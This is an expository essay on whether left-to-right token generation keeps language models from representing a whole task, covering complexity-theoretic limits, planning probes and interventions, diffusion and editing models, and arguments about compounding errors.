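# Does left-to-right generation stop language models from representing a whole task?

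## What does it mean to write left to right, and what would a view of the whole task be?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. To write an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the result, repeating this until the text is complete. Researchers call this autoregressive or left-to-right generation. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the dominant approach in *Diffusion Language Models*, which is about its main competitor, models that refine a whole passage over several passes.

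Critics object that a model writing left to right never deletes a token, so all later text must follow from what it has already written. A person writing a long program would probably sketch it first, and would go back to fix the beginning after reaching the end. *SDAR* (2025), which proposes a hybrid method, calls the left-to-right bias an "Achilles' heel" for holistic reasoning. *A new approach for encoding code and assisting code understanding* (2024) attributes to Microsoft Research the view that GPT models pick each word by a local and greedy process, "without a global understanding of the task or the output".

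That criticism starts from the order in which a model produces words and draws a conclusion about what happens inside the network as it does so. It is right about the order, but the conclusion needs an argument, and the way these models work supports it less than critics tend to assume.

### One token at a time

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example prompt "So long and thanks for". Its example model assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Always choosing the most probable token produces generic, repetitive text, so in practice programs sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to some version of these probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step.

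The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, an identity that holds for any collection of texts, including those whose writers began with the last sentence. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, as a result, every distribution over sequences has a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly.

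The first factor, p(x₁), is the sum of the probabilities of all complete texts that begin with x₁. If a question has ten equally likely good answers, nine beginning with "The" and one with "A", the correct probability for "The" is 0.9, the total probability of those nine complete answers. An ideal predictor's first token therefore already takes account of everything that could follow, so the formula itself is not short-sighted. It does not establish whether a network of realistic size can calculate such sums, or whether training leads it to do so.

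Training also uses next-token prediction, but with the complete text already available. At each position the model receives the correct tokens so far and predicts the next one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is about 0.82. The training program then discards the prediction and feeds in the real token, even if the model gave another token a much higher probability. This procedure, called teacher forcing, means that the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, as it does when generating text. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that two possible failures should be kept separate. A good next-token predictor can go wrong when it continues from its own output, and teacher forcing can fail to produce a good predictor in the first place.

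### What passes from one step to the next

Most language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. The stack has 12 to 96 or more layers, according to an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025). After each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for that token's position, called a hidden state. It uses the top layer's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

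Positions exchange information through attention. Each position produces a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position it may look at, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal. Position 500 can draw on positions 1 to 500 and on nothing to the right.

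A language model passes more than words from one step to the next. At position 500, for example, it reads hidden states from all the earlier positions, and these can hold anything that proved useful in training, including things the model has not written. Models depend on these states a good deal. When the experiments in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) restricted every layer of a trained transformer to the nearest 64 positions, the loss rose by about 0.36 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. This means the probability of the right token fell by about 30 percent on average.

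The bottleneck is how much a model can work out between one token and the next, not which later parts of the text that work can concern. Information moves from earlier tokens to later ones and up through the layers, never down. As *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) explains, a result from a high layer can reach a lower layer at a later step only if the model encodes it in the token it writes, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Each step therefore has a fixed depth of computation, which is too shallow for a long chain of dependent calculations. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, gets around this limit by putting partial results into the text, where the lower layers can read them.

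Because of attention, a network trained only to predict the next token can also learn to compute things that help predict distant ones. Position 40 reads the hidden states at position 1, so the loss at position 40 depends on them, and training adjusts the computation at position 1 to reduce that later loss. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the full training signal as a double sum over each position i and each loss at a position j ≥ i. The terms with j = i improve the immediate prediction, and the rest adjust the computation at position i to improve later ones. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a conflict, because one vector has to serve both purposes. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) identifies another source of signal that bypasses the hidden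 state in question. Every position uses the same weights, so a feature that training builds for one position can appear at another.

Wu and colleagues tested whether later losses have this effect. They gave a small transformer a sequence of random numbers. At each position the correct output was either the current number or, at randomly chosen positions, the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) for the current number therefore helps only at later positions. They also trained a second model in which losses at later positions could not adjust computation at earlier ones. When the correct output was the sum at every position, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.0074, while the restricted one reached 1.26, the same as always answering zero. The ordinary model still did far better when only one position in a hundred required the sum (0.096 against 1.10). Its hidden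 states also contained sin(10x) at the position where it had no immediate use. This is a very clean result, but the task was built to need preparation, and the same team found much less of it in small models trained on ordinary text.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for transformers that learned to predict the output of a process with its own hidden states. The networks' internal vectors carried information about the entire future of the sequence, beyond the next token.

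### Line 1 and line 40

Take a request for a Python function that goes through a shop's orders and returns the total that one named customer has spent. The body runs to forty lines, with refunds, foreign currencies and damaged records to deal with on the way. Line 1 sets up a variable to hold the running totals, and line 40 uses it:

`totals = {}`

`return totals[customer]`

The braces create a dictionary, a table in which a program can look things up by name. Square brackets, `[]`, would create a list, in which a program looks things up by position number. Line 40 looks something up by name, so the braces are right.

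At line 1 the model has to write a name, an equals sign and a pair of braces or brackets before any of the other thirty-nine lines exist. It can still represent a lot about the task at that point, because the request is already in the text and the model can attend to it. The hidden states on line 1 can encode that the function will end with a lookup by customer name, and that can raise the probability of `{}` over `[]`. This doesn't require the wording of any later line.

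At line 40 the model has to write `totals` and not `total` or `sums`. This takes no foresight, because the model can use attention to read the name from line 1, where any name would have worked as long as line 40 repeated it. The choice of braces does depend on code that comes later, though it looks less impressive than keeping a name consistent over forty lines.

Now suppose the model samples `[]` instead, as it will one time in ten if it gives `{}` a probability of 0.9 and `[]` a probability of 0.1. The lines between 1 and 40 may adapt by storing each order as a pair in the list, and line 40 can then search the list, which is clumsy but correct. Or line 40 may do the lookup by name anyway, and the program crashes. Either way, the model can't go back and change the brackets to braces within the same run of text, even if it had an excellent representation of the whole function at line 1.

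Something like the braces case occurs in a real model, over a shorter distance. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a task that required sorting pairs by their second element. The correct code contains `key=lambda x: x[1]`, with a comma before it. When the model was about to write the comma, an internal feature already favoured the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, the "1" never appeared, and the code failed its test.

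### Three strengths of "a view of the whole"

Suppressing the feature was an intervention, in which researchers change a hidden state during generation and see whether the output changes. The other main tool is the probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information out of hidden states. Interventions and probes support different conclusions, so "the model represents the whole task" can mean at least three things.

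In the weakest sense, a model has a view of the whole task if its hidden states contain information about later text. Probes can detect such information, but its presence doesn't show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far ahead, but nobody would say the model was planning. Information about later text isn't always present, either. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained probes on models continuing ordinary text, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses from word frequency.

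A stronger meaning is that information about later text changes the text before it. Hanna and Ameisen's example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because "accountant" is coming. They require that an internal representation of "accountant" cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a model may well represent Austin by the time it reads "Texas", but it would have written "is" next regardless, so the early representation did not affect that word. Only interventions can distinguish the two cases, because a model can hold information about later text without using it. Ma and Rui found rhyme information at the line break of a couplet in large models from three families, but when they swapped in the hidden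 state from a different couplet, the rhyme changed to match in only one model, Gemma-3-27B.

In the strongest sense, a whole-task representation covers the structure of the complete output. For the forty-line function, this would be something like an outline: a loop over the orders, refunds before currencies, a lookup at the end, and the function's approximate length. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into measurable targets for models that reason in writing. If a model has a precise overall plan early on, a probe should be able to recover the coming tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. These targets are sensible, but meeting all of them would show only that the outline was present. To be a whole-task representation in the full sense, the outline must also cause the model to write line 1 as it does. The comma in the sorting task meets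 this causal requirement, but only for a single token eight tokens ahead, which is far less than an outline.

### Four claims in one

The usual criticism also combines at least four separate claims. For example, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, a survey by Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), attributes accumulating errors, the lack of a global plan and the failures of teacher forcing to next-token prediction. It also reports that hidden states contain information about several tokens ahead, which is in tension with the claim that there is no global plan.

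One claim is that a left-to-right model cannot express some outputs. The simple version is false, because the chain rule lets any probability distribution over sequences be written as a product of next-token probabilities. A serious version is about how much computation those probabilities can require. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that predicting some next tokens takes super-polynomial resources, meaning resources that grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. Nobody supposes that the shop function is one of these cases.

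Errors can also build up, because each token has a small chance of being wrong, wrong tokens stay, and a long output has many tokens. This would hurt the function at line 23 as readily as at line 1, and it could happen even if the model had a complete outline.

A third claim is that models do not learn to look ahead. Under teacher forcing the model sees the correct earlier tokens, so it may learn to predict later tokens from them without ever learning to work those later tokens out in advance. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue this using a path-finding task. Their argument conflicts with the one about accumulating errors, which assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. The practical consequences also differ. A checker that detects a bad token and backtracks can correct a model's occasional errors, but it cannot make a model produce the right braces on line 1 if the model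 never learned to connect them with line 40.

The last claim is that the model represents no plan, which is what the phrase "without a global understanding" means. This claim is about hidden states, so the quality of the output can't settle it. A model might write forty sound lines without a plan because each next token was fairly obvious from the text so far, and a model with a plan could still slip on line 23. Evidence for or against the claim has to come from probes and interventions.

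## Are there outputs that a left-to-right model cannot produce?

The chain rule implies that, for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor reproduces it. This guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a particular network can compute them.

Each of them is a ratio of two sums. If Z(s) is the total probability of all complete texts that begin with s, then the probability that token x comes after s is

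p(x | s) = Z(s followed by x) / Z(s)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text has 10²⁰⁰ possible continuations of forty tokens, so no computer can add up their probabilities one by one. Often there is a shortcut. For example, in a random string of digits, each digit has probability 1/10 whatever follows it. Where there is no shortcut, a model could look the answer up in a table with an entry for every possible beginning. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) note in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that such a table can fit any distribution up to a given length with little work per token, but its size grows exponentially with that length. Real models have far fewer parameters than that and limited time for each token, which is not enough for some texts.

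### A product and its two factors

Suppose a user asks for two random 300-digit primes followed by their product. With two-digit primes, the text might be "53, 61, 3233". A left-to-right writer can do this. To choose each digit of the first prime, it fills in the remaining digits at random, repeating until the whole number is prime, then writes only the next digit of that prime. About one number in 700 of this size is prime and the test is fast, so the work is manageable. It produces the second prime the same way, then multiplies the two primes and writes the result.

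If the user instead asks for the product first, as in "3233, 53, 61", the triples contain the same numbers as before in a different order. After "3233", the next digit must be 5 or 6, each with probability one half if either prime may come first. To know this, the model has to factor 3233, because the text doesn't show how it got that number.

A program that could write these texts from left to right with the correct probabilities in polynomial time could also factor large numbers in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Suppose the program is given the product of two 300-digit primes chosen by someone else, as if it had written that number itself. In the correct distribution, every text that begins with this number continues with its two factors, so the program would write out the factors. Much of modern cryptography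 depends on the belief that ordinary computers can't factor such numbers in polynomial time. If that belief is right, no polynomial-time program can write these texts from left to right with the correct probabilities.

Approximating the target distribution is no easier than matching it exactly, provided that factoring is hard for typical products and not only for a few. The model could favour products it can factor, but if those make up a millionth of all products, it can match at most a millionth of the distribution, however often it repeats them.

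A transformer can't randomly choose 53 and 61 at the first step and carry them forward in its hidden states, because it calculates those states from the text so far by a fixed procedure. Randomness enters only when a program samples a token. The model could derive a pair of primes from the wording of the prompt, which would satisfy a user who wants a single example, but it would give the same pair every time it received the same prompt. Adding a string of random characters that the user doesn't see would prevent the repetition, because the model could derive a new pair from each string.

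### The theorem of Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for all models that compute each next-token probability in time polynomial in the length of the text and whose number of parameters grows at most polynomially with that length. The models can have any architecture, and their parameters can come from unlimited data and training, or even from an oracle that supplies the best possible values.

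The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P/poly is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time if it is also given a polynomial-length string of advice, which can depend on the input's size but not on the input itself. A model's trained parameters count as such advice because they are fixed before any question arrives, however much computation it took to find them. The assumption is that no polynomial-length advice would let a computer solve every NP problem in polynomial time. This is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but most complexity theorists believe it.

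Each text in the proof is a logical formula followed by values that make it true, such as (A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄) followed by 1101, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Checking a finished text is easy, but writing one from left to right means choosing the first value directly after the formula, and 1 is allowed there only if some solution makes A₁ true. Deciding whether a formula has any solution is the satisfiability problem, SAT, and a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

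Given any formula F, Lin and colleagues build a new formula with one extra variable at the front. The new formula is true only when every variable is 0, or when the extra variable is 1 and the others solve F. It always has a solution, so the model always has a correct answer to write, but the first value can be 1 only if F has a solution. A model that could determine whether the probability of 1 is zero would therefore solve SAT, using its parameters as the advice, and the assumption rules this out.

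So no model in the class gives non-zero probability to every valid text and zero probability to all others. For some distributions, no model in the class reliably gets within any constant factor of the correct non-zero probabilities, even if it uses randomness. For any one text length, a big enough model exists, but the size it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the length.

The obstacle is the left-to-right factorisation, not the difficulty of recognising a valid text. Lin and colleagues describe a simple recurrent network that scores finished texts of this kind, with one unit for every possible clause (a group of three variables joined by "or"). The network switches on the unit for each clause it reads in the formula, then switches off the units for clauses that the values satisfy. If any unit is still on at the end, the text is invalid. The number of units grows only with the cube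 of the text's length.

To escape the theorem, a model has to give up at least one convenience of ordinary language models. Lin and colleagues compare several families:

| Family | Compact parameters | Fast to score a finished text | Fast to sample a text | Sets of valid texts it can capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard left-to-right model | yes | yes | yes | some, but not all, of the sets that a computer can check in polynomial time |
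| Energy-based model | yes | yes | no | all of those sets |
| Left-to-right model with hidden text | yes | no | yes | every set in NP |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any set |

An energy-based model scores each complete text as a whole, and the scores need not add up to one. However, sampling texts from it in the right proportions may take a very long time.

Another option is to keep left-to-right generation but do more computation for each token. The model in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) samples a few possible continuations and uses them to choose the next token. On several tasks, it did better than ordinary transformers with more parameters. This may be useful in practice, but the theorem still applies to models with a polynomial amount of lookahead.

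### Doing the work first, out of sight

Many current models write a chain of thought before the answer, which makes them left-to-right models with hidden text. This fully solves the factoring example, because the model can write 53 and 61 where the user won't see them, multiply them, and then give the user "3233, 53, 61". It can produce a formula with its solution in the same way, by choosing the variables' values first and then writing clauses that they satisfy.

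The hidden text has to come before the visible text, since Lin and colleagues prove that hidden symbols at the end do not expand what a model can express.

The extra hidden tokens take time to generate and can make training harder. The probability of the visible text becomes a sum over every hidden text that could have led to it, and there may be exponentially many of those. Ordinary next-token training relies on that probability, so if the data contains only finished texts, the model needs some other way to learn what belongs in the hidden part.

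Hidden text does not make hard problems easy. If the user supplies a 600-digit number and asks for its factors, the model has no earlier choice to write down and has to search for them. A left-to-right transformer can carry out any computation given enough intermediate steps, but the number of steps grows with the work required.

### Writing in any order, and editing

*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares left-to-right writing with two methods that drop the fixed order. In masked diffusion, a model starts from blanks and fills them in any order. The other method is more general and can also blank out, insert and delete tokens.

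They found that being able to write in any order adds little by itself. A left-to-right model with a constant number of extra layers can imitate a diffusion model that fills one blank at a time, by writing a position and then a token at every step. For the shop function in the previous section, it could write "line 40: `return totals[customer]`" and then "line 1: `totals = {}`", and a simple program would put the lines in order afterwards. The text becomes about twice as long. The proof gives both models the same kind of network, in which every position can attend to every other, including the blanks still to come, so it isolates the effect of order and doesn't compare the models that companies sell. Diffusion does gain speed when it fills many blanks at once. For instance, it can decide whether a network of points is connected in a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the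 network's size.

The two kinds of model also share a limit on computation. A pass over S tokens takes about S² operations, and a model that never erases anything can make at most S passes before the text is full, so neither kind can solve a problem that needs much more than S³ operations. This follows from counting operations and requires no unproved assumption.

Erasing lets a model do more computation in a text of a given length, because it can reuse the same tokens as working memory. Yang and colleagues prove that an editing model can run any computation that needs S words of memory using a text whose length is proportional to S. Such a model can therefore solve many NP-hard problems in a text of reasonable length, though it may still need exponentially many passes.

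They also tested the idea on Sudoku, where their editing model solved 99.28 percent of puzzles after training on 100 of them. A left-to-right model trained on 1.8 million puzzles solved 87.18 percent, and an any-order diffusion model trained on the same 1.8 million solved 89.49 percent. This comparison somewhat favors the editing model, because each of its 100 training puzzles supplied about 25,000 worked steps from a solver that backtracks. The left-to-right model solved only 9.73 percent when its training gave no guidance on which cells to fill first.

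One of their theorems does identify something that a left-to-right transformer cannot write. It concerns strings of two or more kinds of "two-sided" brackets, in which a bracket and its partner cancel in either order, so `)(` is as acceptable as `()`. Any beginning can be extended to a valid string, but before the model stops, it has to determine whether everything so far has cancelled. Assuming that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer of fixed depth can't do that for strings of every length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that count their inputs, and NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The editing model doesn't need this check because it inserts brackets in matching pairs.

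Yang and colleagues present this as an example from coding. I think that overstates it, because programming languages use one-sided brackets, which circuits of fixed depth can check. A left-to-right model with hidden text could also keep a list of the brackets that haven't yet cancelled.

Yang and colleagues also prove that no left-to-right transformer of fixed depth can reproduce every editing process by listing the edits one after another, but their proof depends on an unproved conjecture about how hard it is to track an item through insertions and deletions. Their results are consistent with this in an experiment where models had to cut as few links as possible in a graph to disconnect two given points. A left-to-right model that wrote out every edit succeeded on 90.32 percent of graphs with four points and 0.30 percent of those with six, while the editing model stayed above 99.9 percent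 up to ten points. At six points, the left-to-right model handled about 2,083 tokens per problem and the editing model about 114, so length probably explains part of the gap.

### The assumptions after October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other hardness results. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause) with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of order n · log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation.

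None of the results in this section depends on that hypothesis. Lin and colleagues assume that SAT cannot be solved in polynomial time with polynomial-size advice, and the new running times still grow faster than any polynomial.

The new algorithms do bear on their construction in one respect, because both count a formula's solutions as well as finding out whether it has any. In texts made of a formula and its solution, the probability that the first value is 1 is the number of solutions with A₁ true divided by the total number of solutions. The algorithms can therefore compute the probabilities that a left-to-right model needs in less than exponential time. This has no practical effect, because OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, according to Szeider in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

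The assumptions that NP is not contained in P/poly, that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and that factoring is hard are all unproved, as is the conjecture about tracking edits. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would disprove the assumptions behind both the theorem of Lin and colleagues and the factoring argument. Lin and colleagues also proved, without relying on any such assumption, that if a model's parameters can't grow with the length of the text, some distributions have next-token probabilities that no program can compute, even though scoring a finished text is easy.

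### Ordinary text and code

These theorems concern texts of unlimited length and distributions that researchers built to contain hard problems. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most sets of easily checked texts cause the same trouble. They do argue that language contains such problems, such as judging whether one statement follows from another, which is NP-hard in general. But people write and reason without solving the worst cases of NP-hard problems, and a model that imitates them doesn't have to solve those cases either.

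People do, however, write out of order. A crime novelist usually decides who did it before planting the clues, but the published book begins with the clues. Predicting each next word exactly, in the order readers see it, may be very hard.

The correct probability of a word in chapter one of a crime novel is a sum over every plot that could include it. Writing a good crime novel doesn't require this sum, because the model can settle on one culprit in its hidden text.

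Most requests are like this. A user who asks for a function wants one that works, and doesn't care whether the model would write other working versions in the right proportions. The model can choose the right braces for line 1 of the shop function without adding up the probabilities of all possible programs.

Order causes more trouble when an early line states a result computed from later text, such as a test that gives the expected output above the code that produces it, or a file that starts with a checksum (a number computed from the rest of its contents). Either calculation may be too long for a single step, even though neither is NP-hard. The model can use hidden text, or it can write that line last and let a program move it to the top.

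Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of how much worse models predict ordinary prose because they work left to right. They multiplied the probability from a left-to-right model by a learned score for the whole text, and tested this with two architectures on encyclopedia articles, reviews and news. Prediction improved in every setting, but only slightly. Energy-based models they trained without a left-to-right model predicted held-out text worse than ordinary left-to-right models did.

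## Do small errors add up until a long output fails?

A text can be well within a model's reach and still come out wrong if the model slips on the way. The best-known version of this worry belongs to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the startup AMI Labs. He supposes that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

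P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For an error rate of e = 0.01 per token and n = 200 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or roughly 0.13. At 1,000 tokens it is about 0.00004. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the length at which the chance of success falls to one half as roughly 0.69/e, which is about 70 tokens at a 1 percent error rate and 700 at 0.1 percent.

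According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Bengio and colleagues formalised the idea in 2015 as exposure bias, a side effect of teacher forcing, a training method that never exposes a model to its own mistakes. Miranda traces LeCun's formula to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022, while *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" from a debate in March 2023. LeCun was still using the formula at a New York University seminar in September 2025. In his slides, which the trade publication PPC Land reported, he acknowledged the assumption that errors are independent and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In April 2026 he dismissed language models as a route to human-level intelligence on other grounds, arguing that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their own actions (Brown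 University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for length and find that a system that gets each step right with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with overall success rate s. For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. Each of these improvements in accuracy would barely show on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

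### Constant, independent, unrecoverable

Miranda identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. How much each assumption matters depends on what counts as an error.

Suppose an error is a token after which no correct answer is possible. Recovery is then impossible by definition, and the formula needs only a small correction. If eₜ is the chance of such a token at step t, given that all is well so far, the probability of success is exactly

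(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

Language models can recover from most ordinary mistakes. If a model writes "17 × 24 = 398" in its chain of thought, it can still notice the mistake and finish with 408. One percent may be a fair guess for the rate of ordinary mistakes, but it is far too high for the rate of mistakes a model can't recover from. LeCun's argument uses the rate of ordinary mistakes but assumes the model can't recover from any of them.

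The error rate also varies from token to token. Many tokens in a program are almost fully determined by the text before them, such as a closing bracket or the second use of a variable's name. *Beyond Exponential Decay* therefore keeps the token-by-token calculation but sorts tokens by their long-range dependencies. If one token in twenty has a 1 percent chance of error and the rest have almost none, a 200-token answer contains ten risky tokens and succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

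How often long outputs fail depends on whether errors are independent, not only on the average error rate. Suppose a model misreads the question in half of its attempts and then errs on 2 percent of tokens, while in the other half it never errs. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but 51 percent of its 200-token answers are correct, and that share stays near 50 percent for longer answers.

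Some recent theory still assumes that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares an output with a reference answer of the same length, using a distance measure that cannot shrink as the two texts grow, so later tokens never undo an earlier error. This suits a password or a table of figures, but not a chain of thought, in which a model can write a wrong intermediate result and then revise it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* credits the writer Gwern with making this point in reply to LeCun, and with evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence.

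Exposure bias isn't inevitable, even in theory. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that ordinary next-token training can avoid amplifying errors entirely if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution. A model of limited size probably has no such setting for all the text on the internet, so errors may still compound, but the result shows that LeCun's conclusion isn't certain.

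### A writer that can get back on track

Miranda's alternative is a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of returning from the second to the first. Take the same 1 percent chance of leaving the track at each step and add a 20 percent chance of getting back. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

pₜ₊₁ = 0.99 pₜ + 0.2 (1 − pₜ)

The probability p stops changing when departures balance returns, at 0.01p = 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95. It gets there within about ten steps and stays there for the rest of the text.

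| Steps | No departure at any step | On track at the end, 20% chance of return | On track at the end, 2% chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The figure of 0.95 is the chance that the text is on track at a given step. The chance that it has never gone off track is still 0.13 after 200 steps. Which number matters depends on the task. When a model reasons at length and then gives a short answer, the user needs only the last stretch to be right. For a 20-token answer after 180 steps of reasoning, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.78. When every line stays in the finished product, as in a legal contract, bad text written while the model was off track remains even if the model later recovers. Similarly, if an agent deletes the wrong files while off track, getting back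 on track doesn't undo the damage.

The ability to recover from errors slows the exponential decay LeCun describes, often by a lot, but prevents it only if every error can be repaired. If one step in 10,000 introduces an error that can't be repaired, about 98 percent of 200-step outputs will avoid such an error, but only 37 percent of 10,000-step outputs will.

In May 2026, Miranda proposed testing which curve fits real systems by measuring success at different lengths for a model whose steps go through a strict checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean. The proposal included no results. Others have measured how success falls with length, but without such a checker.

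### Adding numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The researchers supplied both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), and varied only the number of steps.

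The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without any reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn would produce the same result, but the actual rate started near zero and rose as the conversation went on. Errors carried over from earlier totals don't explain this rise, because the researchers counted an update as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

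To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. When they replaced all earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the text. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more with each increase in the number of errors. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to produce likely continuations tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, length had almost no effect over 100 turns, but errors in the history still lowered accuracy.

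Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task, weakens the tendency to continue whatever came before. It may also be that the thinking from earlier turns was no longer in the text. Deleting old turns helped models that don't think first, but this only works when each step depends on little more than the latest total. Telling models to check their previous total helped much less. The Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors during the checks.

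The team then gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. With one, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5, all 2025 models. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. But the test scored only the final sum, so GPT-5 may have made more errors and corrected them.

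These results are more relevant to LeCun's conclusion than to his arithmetic. Every model in the study wrote left to right, so that can't explain why one managed six steps and another two thousand.

These failures are not evidence that the models lacked a view of the whole task. No step depends on a later one, so such a view would not have helped.

Sinha and colleagues examined records of failed agents on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning when agents answered research questions, 48 percent when they did household chores in a text-based simulation, and 33 percent when they shopped online. They warn that deciding which step was wrong is subjective in such tasks, so these are rough estimates.

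### Decay that is not exponential

If mistakes breed mistakes, the true curve should fall faster than LeCun's. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple version in which each earlier error adds to the chance of failure at later steps. If the chance of failure is q at the first step and a coefficient c stands for the influence of past errors, then at step t it is approximately

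q (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

If the failure rate starts at 1 percent (q = 0.01) and is multiplied by 1.01 at each step (c = 0.01), it reaches 2.7 percent by step 100. The chance of getting all 100 steps right is then 0.18, compared with 0.37 if the rate stays at 1 percent. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

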